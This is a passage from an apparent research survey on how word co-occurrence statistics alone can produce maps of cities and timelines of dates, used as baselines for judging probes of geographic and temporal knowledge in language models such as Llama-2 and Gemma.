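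If a trained model clearly beats this baseline, it must have learned something from text that makes its activations match the map better. Shared tokens, name length and the architecture can't explain the difference. The gap might be smaller for obscure places, because training doesn't completely replace the initial random vectors. Papadimitriou and Prince found that in Pythia and OLMo, the distances between rare words still partly matched the random ones from before training, but the distances between the most frequent words no longer did.

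Comparing a trained model with an untrained network can't show what the trained model learned. It may have learned where Bergerac and Aurillac are, or only that similar words appear near both names. Static word vectors are also trained on text, so they could beat an untrained network even if they represent nothing about position beyond those associations.

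## Maps recovered from word co-occurrence

More than a decade before Gurnee and Tegmark looked for a map in Llama-2, psychologists drew rough maps from newspaper text using only counts of which words occur together. They relied on the principle that "cities that are located together are debated together". Co-occurrence is a harder baseline to beat than spelling or random weights because the counts come from the kind of text that language models learn from.

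### Fifty American cities in three newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, used samples of three to five million words from each of three newspapers, all from the mid-1990s. They chose 50 of the largest US cities and drew a map from each newspaper:

1. Split the text into paragraphs, drop those under 100 words, and count how often each word occurs in each paragraph. For the *New York Times* this gives a table of 53,263 words by 35,299 paragraphs.
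2. Weight the counts so that words spread evenly over all the paragraphs matter little.
3. Compress the table with singular value decomposition, which keeps the directions in which the rows vary most. Each word now has a vector of 300 numbers.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the vectors of every pair of cities.
5. Convert the similarities to distances and place the cities on a plane so that the distances between them match as closely as possible. This is multidimensional scaling.

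The first three steps are known as latent semantic analysis (LSA). In a sample this small, Memphis and Nashville might never appear in the same paragraph, but their vectors can still be similar after the compression because both cities appear with words like *Tennessee*.

Louwerse and Zwaan used bidimensional regression to compare the result with the real map. This method shifts, rotates and scales the whole text map to bring the cities as close as possible to their true positions. The square of the resulting *r* is the share of the variation in the cities' true positions that the fitted map accounts for.

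| Newspaper | Longitude | Latitude | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Because the regression fits a rotation and a scale, *r* cannot be negative, and even a meaningless map gets a positive score. Over all shuffles of *n* cities, *r*² averages exactly 1/(*n* − 1), which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.14 for 50 cities. Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai (2012), in *The Chinese Route Argument*, ran 1,000 simulations with 48 cities and got an average *r* of 0.13. The *New York Times* value of 0.28 is about twice the chance level, and roughly 2% of shuffles would reach it.

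Louwerse and Zwaan also checked whether any one of LSA's 300 dimensions correlated with latitude or longitude. The best correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.49. With 50 cities, the best of 300 unrelated lists of numbers would reach about 0.4 by chance, so these correlations are no evidence that LSA had a dimension for latitude or longitude.

The text maps had some odd features. New York and New Orleans had a cosine similarity of 0.88, presumably because both names contain *new*. Each newspaper's text also tended to give the largest errors for cities near where the paper was published. For example, the *Los Angeles Times* gave larger errors for western cities than the two New York papers did, and smaller ones for the Midwest.

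### State names in datelines

Louwerse and Zwaan worried that newspaper stories often open with the city they come from, followed by its state. LSA could then give Memphis and Nashville similar vectors just because the same state name follows both.

To rule out an effect of shared state names, they counted how often two of the 50 cities occurred within four or five words of each other in a Google collection of phrases from a trillion words of web text. These counts ignore every word except the city names. Multidimensional scaling on the counts gave an *r* of 0.32, within the range of the newspaper results, but used about 250,000 times as much text.

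Datelines are less of a problem for a null baseline than for Louwerse and Zwaan, who wanted to know whether people write about neighbouring cities together. Datelines could produce the same pattern. A null baseline measures how much of a map simple text statistics can produce, and the language model's training text probably contained datelines too.

### Human sketches and city sizes

Louwerse and Zwaan asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the same 50 cities on a sheet of paper with no borders drawn on it. The students' average positions correlated with true longitude at 0.81 and with true latitude at 0.83, well above the correlations for any of the newspapers. But the sketches scored only 0.56 in bidimensional regression, not significantly different from any newspaper's score.

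Whether the students beat the newspapers depends on the measure. Louwerse and Zwaan don't explain the drop from over 0.8 to 0.56. One factor may be that the regression scales both axes equally, which penalises a sketch that is too tall or too wide. An affine regression, which can stretch each axis separately, would have given the same average positions at least 0.81.

The number of times a newspaper mentioned a city correlated with the city's population at 0.85 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.84 for the *New York Times* and 0.61 for the *Los Angeles Times*, compared with 0.51 for the students' own estimates. New York has by far the most people and the most mentions in both New York papers, which raises those two correlations. In the *Los Angeles Times* sample, Washington was mentioned most, despite a population of only about 600,000. A probe that recovers city populations from a model's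 activations has to do so more accurately than a baseline that uses only the number of mentions.

### What tuning and known locations add

Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, repeated the newspaper analysis with more text and varied the settings one at a time. They also tried giving the method the true locations of 49 cities and asking it to place only the fiftieth, repeating this for each city. The table shows the range of *r*, averaged over the three newspapers:

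| Setting varied | Text alone | With 49 known locations |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum document length | 0.24–0.66 | 0.63–0.68 |
| Number of documents (20,000 to 100,000) | 0.46–0.61 | 0.63–0.65 |
| Numbers per word (50 or more) | 0.49–0.66 | 0.58–0.68 |

With text alone, changing which short documents were left out raised the result from 0.24 to 0.66. An investigator who used a poor setting could easily conclude that a language model far outperformed text statistics.

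The value of 0.66 is slightly inflated. Recchia and Louwerse chose the settings whose results best matched the true map, which is like reporting the score from a model's best layer. They also used the affine regression, which never gives a map a lower score than the single-scale version and often gives a higher one. For 50 cities, the affine regression's chance level is about 0.20.

Knowing 49 locations raised the best result only from 0.66 to 0.68, though it made the method much less sensitive to the settings. A different method with far more known locations did much better. Recchia and Louwerse took 1,283 other US places with known coordinates and measured how strongly each was associated with each of the 50 cities in the trillion-word collection. The measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how many times more often two names occur together than they would if they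 were independent:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂ ( *P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*) *P*(*y*)) )

One method estimates each city's location from the *k* places that have the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with it. The method finds the place nearest to all *k*, drops any that are more than 600 miles from that place, and averages the coordinates of the rest. The correlation with the true map was between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on *k*.

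Recchia and Louwerse warn that this does not make the method better than LSA, because the method used far more text and far more known locations. A probe also learns from true coordinates, so 0.78 to 0.91 is the fairer comparison for it. A distance correlation is not fitted to coordinates, so it should be compared with the results from text alone.

The choice of word vectors matters as well. Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, fitted a regularised linear map from word vectors to positions on the globe using 124 cities, and tested it on 316 others:

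| Word vectors | Mean error (km) | Nearest ten cities correct |
|---|---|---|
| LSA | 1,437 | 42% |
| fastText | 1,686 | 34% |
| GloVe, 840 billion tokens | 2,044 | 26% |
| GloVe, 6 billion tokens | 2,604 | 22% |
| GloVe, 6 billion tokens, 50 numbers per word | 3,776 | 14% |
| Random vectors | 10,040 | 3% |

All but one of the trained sets of word vectors in the table have 300 numbers per word. A language model with a mean error of 2,000 km on these cities would be more accurate than every version of GloVe here but less accurate than LSA, a technique from the 1990s. Outperforming one set of static word vectors therefore doesn't show that a model does better than word co-occurrence in general.

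Many of the worst errors came from cities whose names have a more famous meaning. The vector for Kobe mostly reflects the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and the one for Bismarck reflects the German chancellor. A language model can use the surrounding words to work out which meaning applies, so some of its advantage over static vectors could come from this rather than from better information about where the cities are.

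### China and the Middle East

Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai applied the newspaper method to Chinese and Arabic. Their Chinese text came entirely from books, mainly on history and philosophy, so newspaper datelines can't explain the Chinese result. Their Arabic text was about half history and two-fifths fiction, drawn from both books and news.

| | 48 Chinese cities | 50 Middle Eastern cities |
|---|---|---|
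| Latitude | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Longitude | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Both together | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Mentions and population | 0.47 | 0.61 |

The scores for both coordinates together are at least as high as those from the American newspapers. But the positions Louwerse and colleagues published for every city on the text maps show how crude a map that scores above 0.5 can be. On the Chinese map, Hong Kong is closer to Xi'an, which is actually about 1,400 km away, than to Kowloon, which is part of Hong Kong.

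The Middle Eastern map mostly separates cities by country. Eighteen of the 19 Iranian cities lie together at one end of the axis that tracks longitude, and the Iraqi cities form a separate group. The Saudi and Syrian cities share another group, in which Aleppo is almost on top of Dammam, although the two cities are actually more than 1,500 km apart.

For the 19 Iranian cities alone, the correlations calculated from the published positions are −0.08 for latitude and −0.06 for longitude, compared with 0.41 and 0.57 for all 50 cities. Nineteen cities are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but the overall score clearly depends on distinguishing Iran from its neighbours. Text statistics can therefore produce a significant correlation with little or no information about where cities lie within a country, as the country groups did in earlier examples.

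### Compass words and Middle-earth

A map from multidimensional scaling has no north. The regression has to rotate it into place using the true map, so the text alone doesn't determine which side is which. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, avoided this by taking the directions from the text too. For 25 European capitals, they defined

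linguistic latitude = cos(city, *North*) − cos(city, *South*)

and a linguistic longitude in the same way from *East* and *West*. They used fastText vectors in eight languages: English, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Dutch and Norwegian.

True latitude accounted for 24% of the variance in linguistic latitude, and true longitude for 10% of the variance in linguistic longitude, which are correlations of about 0.49 and 0.32. These look no better than the newspaper results, but this method does not fit a rotation or scale, which would raise the score. The vectors must associate the word *North* more with northern capitals than with southern ones. Some of the match could come from spelling, since fastText builds its vectors partly from sequences of letters.

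Another complication is that text about real places can include coordinates and distances copied from an atlas. In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, Louwerse and Benesh (2012) studied Middle-earth, a fictional world where this is much less likely. They found that co-occurrence of city names in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* alone predicted the cities' longitude and latitude on the map of Middle-earth.

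Louwerse and Benesh also compared people who had read the books with people who had only studied the map. According to *Geographical Estimates are Explained by Perceptual Simulation and Language Statistics* (Tillman, Hutchinson and Louwerse, 2013), the map learners' sketches were closer to the true map, while the readers' sketches were closer to the map computed from co-occurrence. The readers' errors may have come partly from which places the story mentions together. The same test could help with language models, because a model whose errors resemble those of a co-occurrence map probably relies on similar associations.

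### When cities have to appear together

In real text, neighbouring cities appear together more often, and they also appear with the same words, such as the names of states. To separate these two effects, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (*Reconstructing Maps from Text*, 2020) made three maps of 20 invented cities, one random, one clustered and one circular. They then generated 10,000 statements about each map, such as "A north_of B" or "A near_to B".

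Every pair of cities appeared equally often in one version, while nearby pairs appeared more often in the other. (The printed formula favours distant pairs, but the description and results indicate the opposite.) Avery and colleagues then drew maps using four standard techniques: LSA, GloVe, a variant of word2vec, and PMI with negative values set to zero.

When nearby pairs of cities appeared more often, 23 of the 24 maps scored between 0.67 and 1.00. The exception was LSA on the circular map with only *near* and *far*, which scored 0.09. When every pair appeared equally often, 22 of the 24 maps scored between 0.06 and 0.47. Those scores are no better than chance, because the affine regression has a chance level of 0.32 with only 20 cities. The other two maps, both from the clustered layout with compass directions, scored 0.77. The one shown in the paper doesn't separate the two clusters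 well.

The equal version fails even though its statements give the cities' relative positions. Standard techniques count how often pairs of words occur together, and here every pair of cities has the same count. The compass words don't help, because each statement has a converse. A occurs with *north_of* in "A north_of B" and with *south_of* in "B south_of A", so every city occurs with the two words equally often. The geographic information is in the combination of all three words, and counting pairs discards it.

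Avery and colleagues also tried a model that stores every statement separately. To compare cities A and B, it looks up the statements relating each to a third city C. It counts A and B as more similar if both are *far_from* C, and less similar if A is *near_to* C and B is *far_from* it. Summing over all third cities gave maps that scored between 0.83 and 1.00, even when every pair appeared equally often.

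Direct co-occurrence was therefore necessary for the standard techniques, but only in text with no other clues. Ordinary text has many, such as the words that places share as context. Barenholtz found that the words most associated with southern places in static vectors included *mozambican*, *madagascar* and *dengue*. Words like these can give two places similar vectors even if their names never occur together. The newspaper maps could reflect both direct co-occurrence and shared context, because LSA combines them.

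The experiment also suggests that a language model could learn something these techniques could not, because it processes whole sentences and could use statements like "A is north of B" in the way the storage model does. If a language model's activations beat every co-occurrence baseline, such statements are one possible reason.

### Scores that cannot be ranked

The two-dimensional scores range from 0.28 to 0.91 across real text. The chance level in the table below is the square root of the average *r*² over all shuffles.

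| Text and method | Places | Regression | *r* | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers, LSA | 50 US cities | Single scale | 0.28–0.53 | 0.14 |
| Web phrases, direct counts | 50 US cities | Single scale | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Arabic books and news, LSA | 50 Middle Eastern cities | Single scale | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Chinese books, LSA | 48 Chinese cities | Single scale | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Newspapers, tuned LSA | 50 US cities | Affine | 0.66 | 0.20 |
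| Web phrases and 1,283 known places | 50 US cities | Affine | 0.78–0.91 | 0.20 |

These scores can't be compared directly with distance correlations, which are usually much lower for the same quality of match. In the simulation described earlier, two measurements with a correlation of 0.5 gave distances with a correlation of 0.16. A language model with a distance correlation of 0.4 could therefore match the globe better than a newspaper map with a two-dimensional score of 0.53. Multidimensional scaling also discards everything that doesn't fit on a plane, while a distance correlation normally uses all the dimensions.

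Two studies compared distances pair by pair, but their results are hard to use as baselines. *Onomastics 2.0* (2013) reports a "strikingly high correlation" between the distances between cities and the similarity of their names in a network of Wikipedia co-occurrences. It computes this correlation after sorting the pairs into 1,000 bins by similarity and averaging the distances in each bin, which removes most of the scatter. With 100 pairs in each bin, a correlation of 0.1 across individual pairs would rise to about 0.7 across the bin averages.

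*A map of words* (Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compared fastText vectors for the names of underground stations in five European cities with the distances between the stations. The relationship was highly significant (*p* < 0.001), but with about 128,000 pairs, the reported *F* of 124.7 is equivalent to a partial correlation of only about 0.03. This suggests that text statistics may predict distances much less well within a city than across a country, although the model also adjusts for each station, unlike a plain distance correlation.

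No published figure can therefore serve as a general co-occurrence baseline for distance correlations. An investigator has to compute a baseline from several kinds of text statistics, using the same places and distance measure as in the model test. If the investigator chose the model's layer by its score, they should also choose the settings for the text statistics by score.

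## Why co-occurrence counts have the geometry of a map

Word counts alone gave rough maps from newspapers, web phrases and Chinese books. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. If how often two places occur together depends only on the distance between them, and increases as that distance shrinks, then the distances between vectors learned from the counts must have the same order as the distances on the ground. The argument also covers months and years, and it shows how high a distance correlation can go when text statistics are its only source.

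### How training turns counts into vectors

Pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure of association that Recchia and Louwerse used for place names, also describes what word2vec learns. The PMI of words *k* and *l* is the natural logarithm of *P*ₖₗ / (*P*ₖ*P*ₗ), where *P*ₖₗ is the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of *k* and *l*, and *P*ₖ and *P*ₗ are the words' frequencies.

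Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), proved that word2vec implicitly computes the PMI. Word2vec trains on real pairs of nearby words mixed with random pairs, and adjusts the vectors until the dot product of two words' vectors equals the log odds that the pair is real. With one random pair for every real one, the odds for words *k* and *l* are *P*ₖₗ to *P*ₖ*P*ₗ, so the log odds are the PMI. With *m* random pairs for every real one, every dot product is lower by log *m*.

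The proof assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every pair exactly. In practice they have a few hundred, while a vocabulary of 25,000 words has 625 million entries in its PMI table. Many of those entries are minus infinity because their two words never occur together.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which approximation training finds. They simplified word2vec's objective slightly and showed that it then amounts to fitting the dot products, by least squares, to the normalised co-occurrence matrix

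*M*\*ₖₗ = (*P*ₖₗ − *P*ₖ*P*ₗ) / (½(*P*ₖₗ + *P*ₖ*P*ₗ))

*M*\* is close to PMI for moderate associations but always stays between −2 and 2. For two words that occur together twice as often as chance predicts, *M*\* is 0.67 and PMI is 0.69. At ten times chance, the values are 1.64 and 2.30.

An eigenvector of *M*\* is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by *M*\* only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. Vectors with *d* numbers per word fit *M*\* best when they use the *d* eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. The model learns these eigenvectors in roughly that order, largest eigenvalue first, because the time each one takes is roughly inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. Trained on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the simplified model gave vectors very similar to those of word2vec.

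### From co-occurrence to distance

The 2026 theory adds one assumption about language, which its authors call translation symmetry. For words that belong to a continuum such as the calendar or a map, co-occurrence depends only on the distance between them once it has been corrected for frequency:

*M*\*ₖₗ = *C*(*d*ₖₗ)

Here *d*ₖₗ is the real distance, and the kernel *C* is the same function for every pair. For example, April should be as strongly associated with June as September is with November, because both pairs are two months apart.

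Suppose also that the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce *M*\* exactly. (This requires *M*\* to have no negative eigenvalues.) The dot product of the vectors for *k* and *l* is then *C*(*d*), and the dot product of any vector with itself is *C*(0). The squared distance between the two vectors is therefore

|**w**ₖ − **w**ₗ|² = **w**ₖ·**w**ₖ + **w**ₗ·**w**ₗ − 2**w**ₖ·**w**ₗ = 2[*C*(0) − *C*(*d*)]

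If *C* always falls as *d* rises, the right-hand side rises with *d*. The distances between vectors then have the same ranking as the real distances, so the Spearman correlation is 1. Cosine distance, which equals 1 − *C*(*d*)/*C*(0), gives the same ranking.

Word co-occurrence can therefore produce arbitrarily high distance correlations. The values in earlier sections are well below 1 because, in real text, factors other than distance also affect which places occur together.

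The Pearson correlation is usually below 1 even if the assumption holds. For example, if *C*(*d*) = exp(−*d*/10) for the years 1900 to 1999, association drops by about 63% with every ten years of separation. The vectors for 1900 and 1940 are almost as far apart as those for 1900 and 1999, because both pairs have almost no association. The Pearson correlation is about 0.70, although the Spearman correlation is exactly 1.

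The earlier example of towns with many smoothly varying properties follows the same formula, with *C*(*k*) = 0.7ᵏ for towns *k* steps apart. A network that encodes many facts about climate and wages can have the same distances as one that encodes only which names occur together, so we can't use a distance correlation to distinguish them.

### Four seasons on a circle

The calculation is short enough to do by hand for the four seasons. Suppose *C* is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. Neighbours then occur together 1.5 times as often as chance predicts, and opposites about 1.1 times as often. The matrix is

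| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Its eigenvectors are simple patterns over the seasons. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has the eigenvalue 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9. Winter against summer, (1, 0, −1, 0), has 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and spring against autumn has the same. The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3. Scaling each pattern to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the vectors:

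| | All alike | Winter–summer | Spring–autumn | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Spring | 0.69 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| Summer | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Autumn | 0.69 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.27 |

The first column is the same for every season, so it doesn't affect the distances. The two middle columns put the seasons at equal intervals round a circle in calendar order, and this order comes entirely from three association strengths. With all four columns, the squared distance is 2(1 − 0.4) = 1.2 between neighbours and 2(1 − 0.1) = 1.8 between opposites.

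### Circles, open loops and slow waves

With more items on a loop, the eigenvectors are still waves. Karkada and colleagues prove that for evenly spaced items on a loop, every principal component of the word vectors is a sine or cosine of the item's position. (Principal components are the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, in decreasing order.) In the data, co-occurrence of months and of years falls off roughly exponentially. For a kernel exp(−*d*/σ), with positions scaled to run from −1 to 1, a wave of frequency *k* has a squared amplitude of about

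2σ / (1 + σ²*k*²)

Slow waves are therefore the largest. For the months of the year, the first two components complete one cycle per year and form a circle. The next two complete two cycles per year, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

Years have a beginning and an end, so their waves differ slightly from those of a cycle. The first component separates early years from late ones, and the second separates the middle from both ends. Plotting the first against the second gives an open loop, and further components add ripples. This would explain the bending curve that Modell and colleagues found for years in GPT-2 small.

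A map needs waves in two directions. US states are unevenly spaced, so no formula gives their components, but one can compute them from a table of distances. The leading components vary slowly across the country, for instance from one coast to the other.

### What a probe should find

The theory also predicts how well a linear probe can recover positions. The probe has to build a straight line out of waves, and each extra wave improves the fit. For many evenly spaced items on a loop, the proof gives these values for the best possible fit:

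| Principal components used | R² |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.94 |
| 40 | 0.97 |

On a line or loop, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/*r* for *r* components. On a map, the theory's upper limit on the error shrinks only as 1/√*r*, so halving it takes four times as many components. The table holds for any kernel under which slower waves are larger, because a probe can scale up weak components by any amount. A distance correlation, by contrast, depends on each wave's strength.

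Karkada and colleagues checked this on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, they fitted a probe to 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on another 60. As they added components, the fitting error fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the test years jumped when the number of components reached 60, the number of years in the fit, but a penalty on large weights removed the jump. We should therefore expect a high R² for dates from co-occurrence alone.

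### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

Karkada and colleagues built the word vectors from 2.72 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, using its 25,000 most frequent words. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart, giving adjacent words 16 times the weight of words 16 apart. They computed the vectors directly from the eigenvectors of *M*\*.

The counts support the assumption. Association between months depended mostly on the interval between them and fitted an exponential curve well, except for each month's association with itself. If that exception adds the same amount to every word's association with itself, it increases all the squared distances equally and leaves their ranking unchanged.

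The word vectors formed the predicted circle for months and the predicted open loop for the years 1700 to 2020. So did the activations of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B at the last token of prompts such as "In the year 1776". For both months and years, the predicted curves used a value of σ estimated from Wikipedia counts. The match with Gemma is more convincing because nothing in the prediction was fitted to the model.

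For the 48 contiguous states, the comparison also included EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns whole texts into vectors. The theoretical kernel was 10 exp(−*d*/20), with *d* in degrees, and the authors chose both numbers by eye. They report that the predicted components barely depend on this choice. The leading components from the word vectors, EmbeddingGemma and Gemma 2 2B all resembled the predicted slow waves, but the evidence is a visual comparison of coloured maps. The paper gives no distance correlation for any of the models.

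Theory about word vectors might also hold for language models, even though they process whole sentences, for two reasons. First, several earlier studies found that language models tend to learn simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones. Second, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that attention, averaged over a large body of text, correlates strongly with co-occurrence, so on average a word's activation mixes in information from the words that usually appear near it.

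### Deleting every pair of months

If the circle of months came only from sentences that mention two months, deleting those pairs would destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tried this by setting the association between every pair of months in *M*\* to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. They then computed vectors with 1,000 numbers each. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors closely matched the associations that had been deleted. (They left *May* out when finding the components, because it is also a verb.)

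The information comes from other words. *Ski* occurs more often with *December* than with *August*, and the reverse is true of *beach*. The table still contains the months' associations with such words, which are enough to place each month in the year.

For example, we can add the words *snow*, *blossom*, *beach* and *harvest* to the four seasons, and suppose each has the same associations as its season, both with the seasons and with the other three words. We then replace all 16 associations among the seasons with zeros. No set of vectors can fit this table exactly, because a vector whose dot product with itself is zero has zero length, so its dot product with every other vector is also zero. The best least-squares fit gives the seasons dot products of 0.447, 0.179 and 0.045, each about 45% of its original value (1, 0.4 and 0.1). The squared distances shrink to 0.54 and 0.80, but their ratio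 is unchanged, so the seasons still form a circle.

Real text has far more than four such words. In a simple model where each seasonal word becomes more common around its own time of year, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The 144 deleted entries become negligible by comparison, so the leading eigenvectors hardly change.

Two further tests support this explanation. The months again formed a circle when the table contained only the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal helper words, with the associations between months still deleted. When the helper words were the numbers *one* to *seventeen*, the months had no clear order. The error fell as the number of helper words increased, and fell faster with seasonal words than with random ones.

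Word analogies had shown the same resilience. Word vectors often satisfy *king* − *man* + *woman* ≈ *queen*, and Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) found that such analogies still worked after they removed every sentence containing both words of a pair used in the analogy. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same explanation for this. If attributes such as gender and royalty affect how a word occurs with the whole vocabulary, deleting a few pairs barely changes the main eigenvectors.

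Removing every sentence that names two cities does not create a baseline without text information. A language model trained on the remaining sentences could still form a map from the names of states, rivers and local dishes that appear near each city's name, without combining any statements about where cities are. A stricter control would replace each occurrence of a city name with an independently chosen random one, which keeps the sentences but breaks the link between a name and its usual surroundings.

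This also explains why standard techniques failed on Avery and colleagues' invented cities when every pair occurred equally often. The statements had no words like *ski* or *beach* to carry the information.

### Where real text departs from the theory

Wikipedia has many articles about the two world wars, and the curve for years has kinks at both. Years within the same war have more in common than the interval between them would predict, so the association between two years also depends on which years they are.

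Other information in the vectors can also hide the geography. For the US states, Karkada and colleagues found signals in the dot products from all three kinds of model that distance did not explain. In Gemma 2 2B, the strongest component mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest, and the researchers left it out of their comparison. A model can therefore match the predicted waves well and still have a modest distance correlation.

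Gemma splits years into digits, which makes its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 similar. A kernel that falls steadily with the distance between years would not produce this pattern.

Word vectors with fewer dimensions matched the geography of the states more closely, presumably because truncation removes weaker signals and noise. Researchers building a co-occurrence baseline should therefore try several numbers of dimensions, since the highest may give the weakest baseline.

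The requirement that *M*\* have no negative eigenvalues fails in real data; on Wikipedia, about half of its eigenvalues are negative. A version of the theory allows for this by assuming the same symmetry for the positive and negative parts separately. The simpler version still predicts the shapes and relative strengths of the waves. It usually gets their overall size wrong, but that doesn't affect a correlation.

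A larger difference between word vectors and language models is that language models use context. A static vector for *May* mixes the month with the verb, which puts it out of place on the circle of months. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the names of the months alone, *May* was displaced at every layer. When they began the prompt with "The month of the year is", the displacement faded from layer to layer. The theory describes the statistics of a word over all its uses and does not explain how a model picks out one use.

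### Trees and other shapes

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extended this approach from continua to nested categories, such as owls within birds and birds within animals. They measured the distance between two words by the number of steps between them in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Average association again fell roughly exponentially with distance.

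For a symmetrical tree, they proved that the main components separate large branches before small ones. Among words for organisms, one component divides plants from animals, and the next ones divide birds from fish and flowers from trees. They compared this prediction with word vectors and with the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to predict the next word. On trees of 15 words, both sets of vectors matched the prediction much better than vectors with shuffled labels did.

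This makes the slow waves across the United States harder to interpret. Places also form a hierarchy of towns within states within regions. If association depended on that hierarchy rather than on distance, the first components would still separate large regions before small ones. On a map of 48 states, a division into regions could look much like a slow wave. Telling the two apart requires checking positions within a region, as with the country groups in earlier sections.

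*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to statistics with other kinds of symmetry and recovers the result for loops as a special case.

### A map that needed no co-occurrence

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the circle of months by a different method. They recorded which of 10,000 words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text. They then trained a small network to compress each record to 1,000 numbers or fewer and reconstruct it. The network arranged the months in a circle because the presence of one word helps it reconstruct related words. For instance, a passage that contains *December* is more likely to contain *Christmas*.

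The circle depended on compression. As the number of dimensions grew, the vectors for the months moved towards right angles to each other and the circle disappeared, while Roman numerals kept their order for longer. A network trained on text with strong seasonal patterns can therefore have no circle if it has enough dimensions to store each word separately.

Prieto and colleagues also produced a map from data with no co-occurrence pattern. They trained a small network to give the direction from one city to another, such as north-west from Denver to Seattle, using the 1,000 most populous US cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than any other two. A probe fitted to some of the cities still located the rest with an R² of 0.98.

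The network also used these coordinates. Its accuracy was 98% originally, 93% when the researchers kept only the directions that encoded the coordinates, and 22% when they removed only those directions.

Co-occurrence is therefore enough to produce a map but not necessary, since a network can also form one because its task requires coordinates. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement follows the pattern of co-occurrence in the data. The cities in their experiments had no such pattern, so co-occurrence could not explain the map. In ordinary text, nearby places do occur together, so both explanations predict much the same map. Removing the map from the activations should help distinguish them, because a model that computes with its coordinates should then get directions and distances wrong.

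## Llama-2 compared with static word vectors on places and dates

If word counts alone can arrange cities like a map, a map inside a language model is remarkable only when it is better than the one in the counts. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, made this comparison for 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. For word2vec, they used each name's fixed vector. For BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, they put the name into short sentences such as "He lives in X" and averaged the vectors from the last four layers. They trained probes to predict coordinates from 80% of the cities and measured the average error on the rest:

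| Model | Error with a linear probe (km) | Error with a small neural network as probe (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 3,447 | 2,612 |
| BERT-large | 3,077 | 3,315 |
| RoBERTa-large | 3,686 | 3,876 |
| BERT | 3,780 | 4,195 |
| RoBERTa | 4,148 | 4,278 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 4,613 |
| Shuffled coordinates | 6,870–7,070 | 7,825–8,057 |

All the models did much better than chance, but only BERT-large beat word2vec, and only with the linear probe. Liétard and colleagues concluded that language models encode limited geographic information, and that larger versions encode more.

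Gurnee and Tegmark thought the models were too small. The largest had 345 million parameters, compared with 70 billion for the largest Llama-2. They also pointed out that earlier studies of word vectors covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. But they did not test word vectors on their own data sets, which were much larger.

### Six data sets

Gurnee and Tegmark collected three sets of places and three sets of dated items, and trained a linear probe for each. The table gives their R² for two sizes of Llama-2, next to the R² that Garg later got from the spelling of the same names:

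| Data set | Items | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
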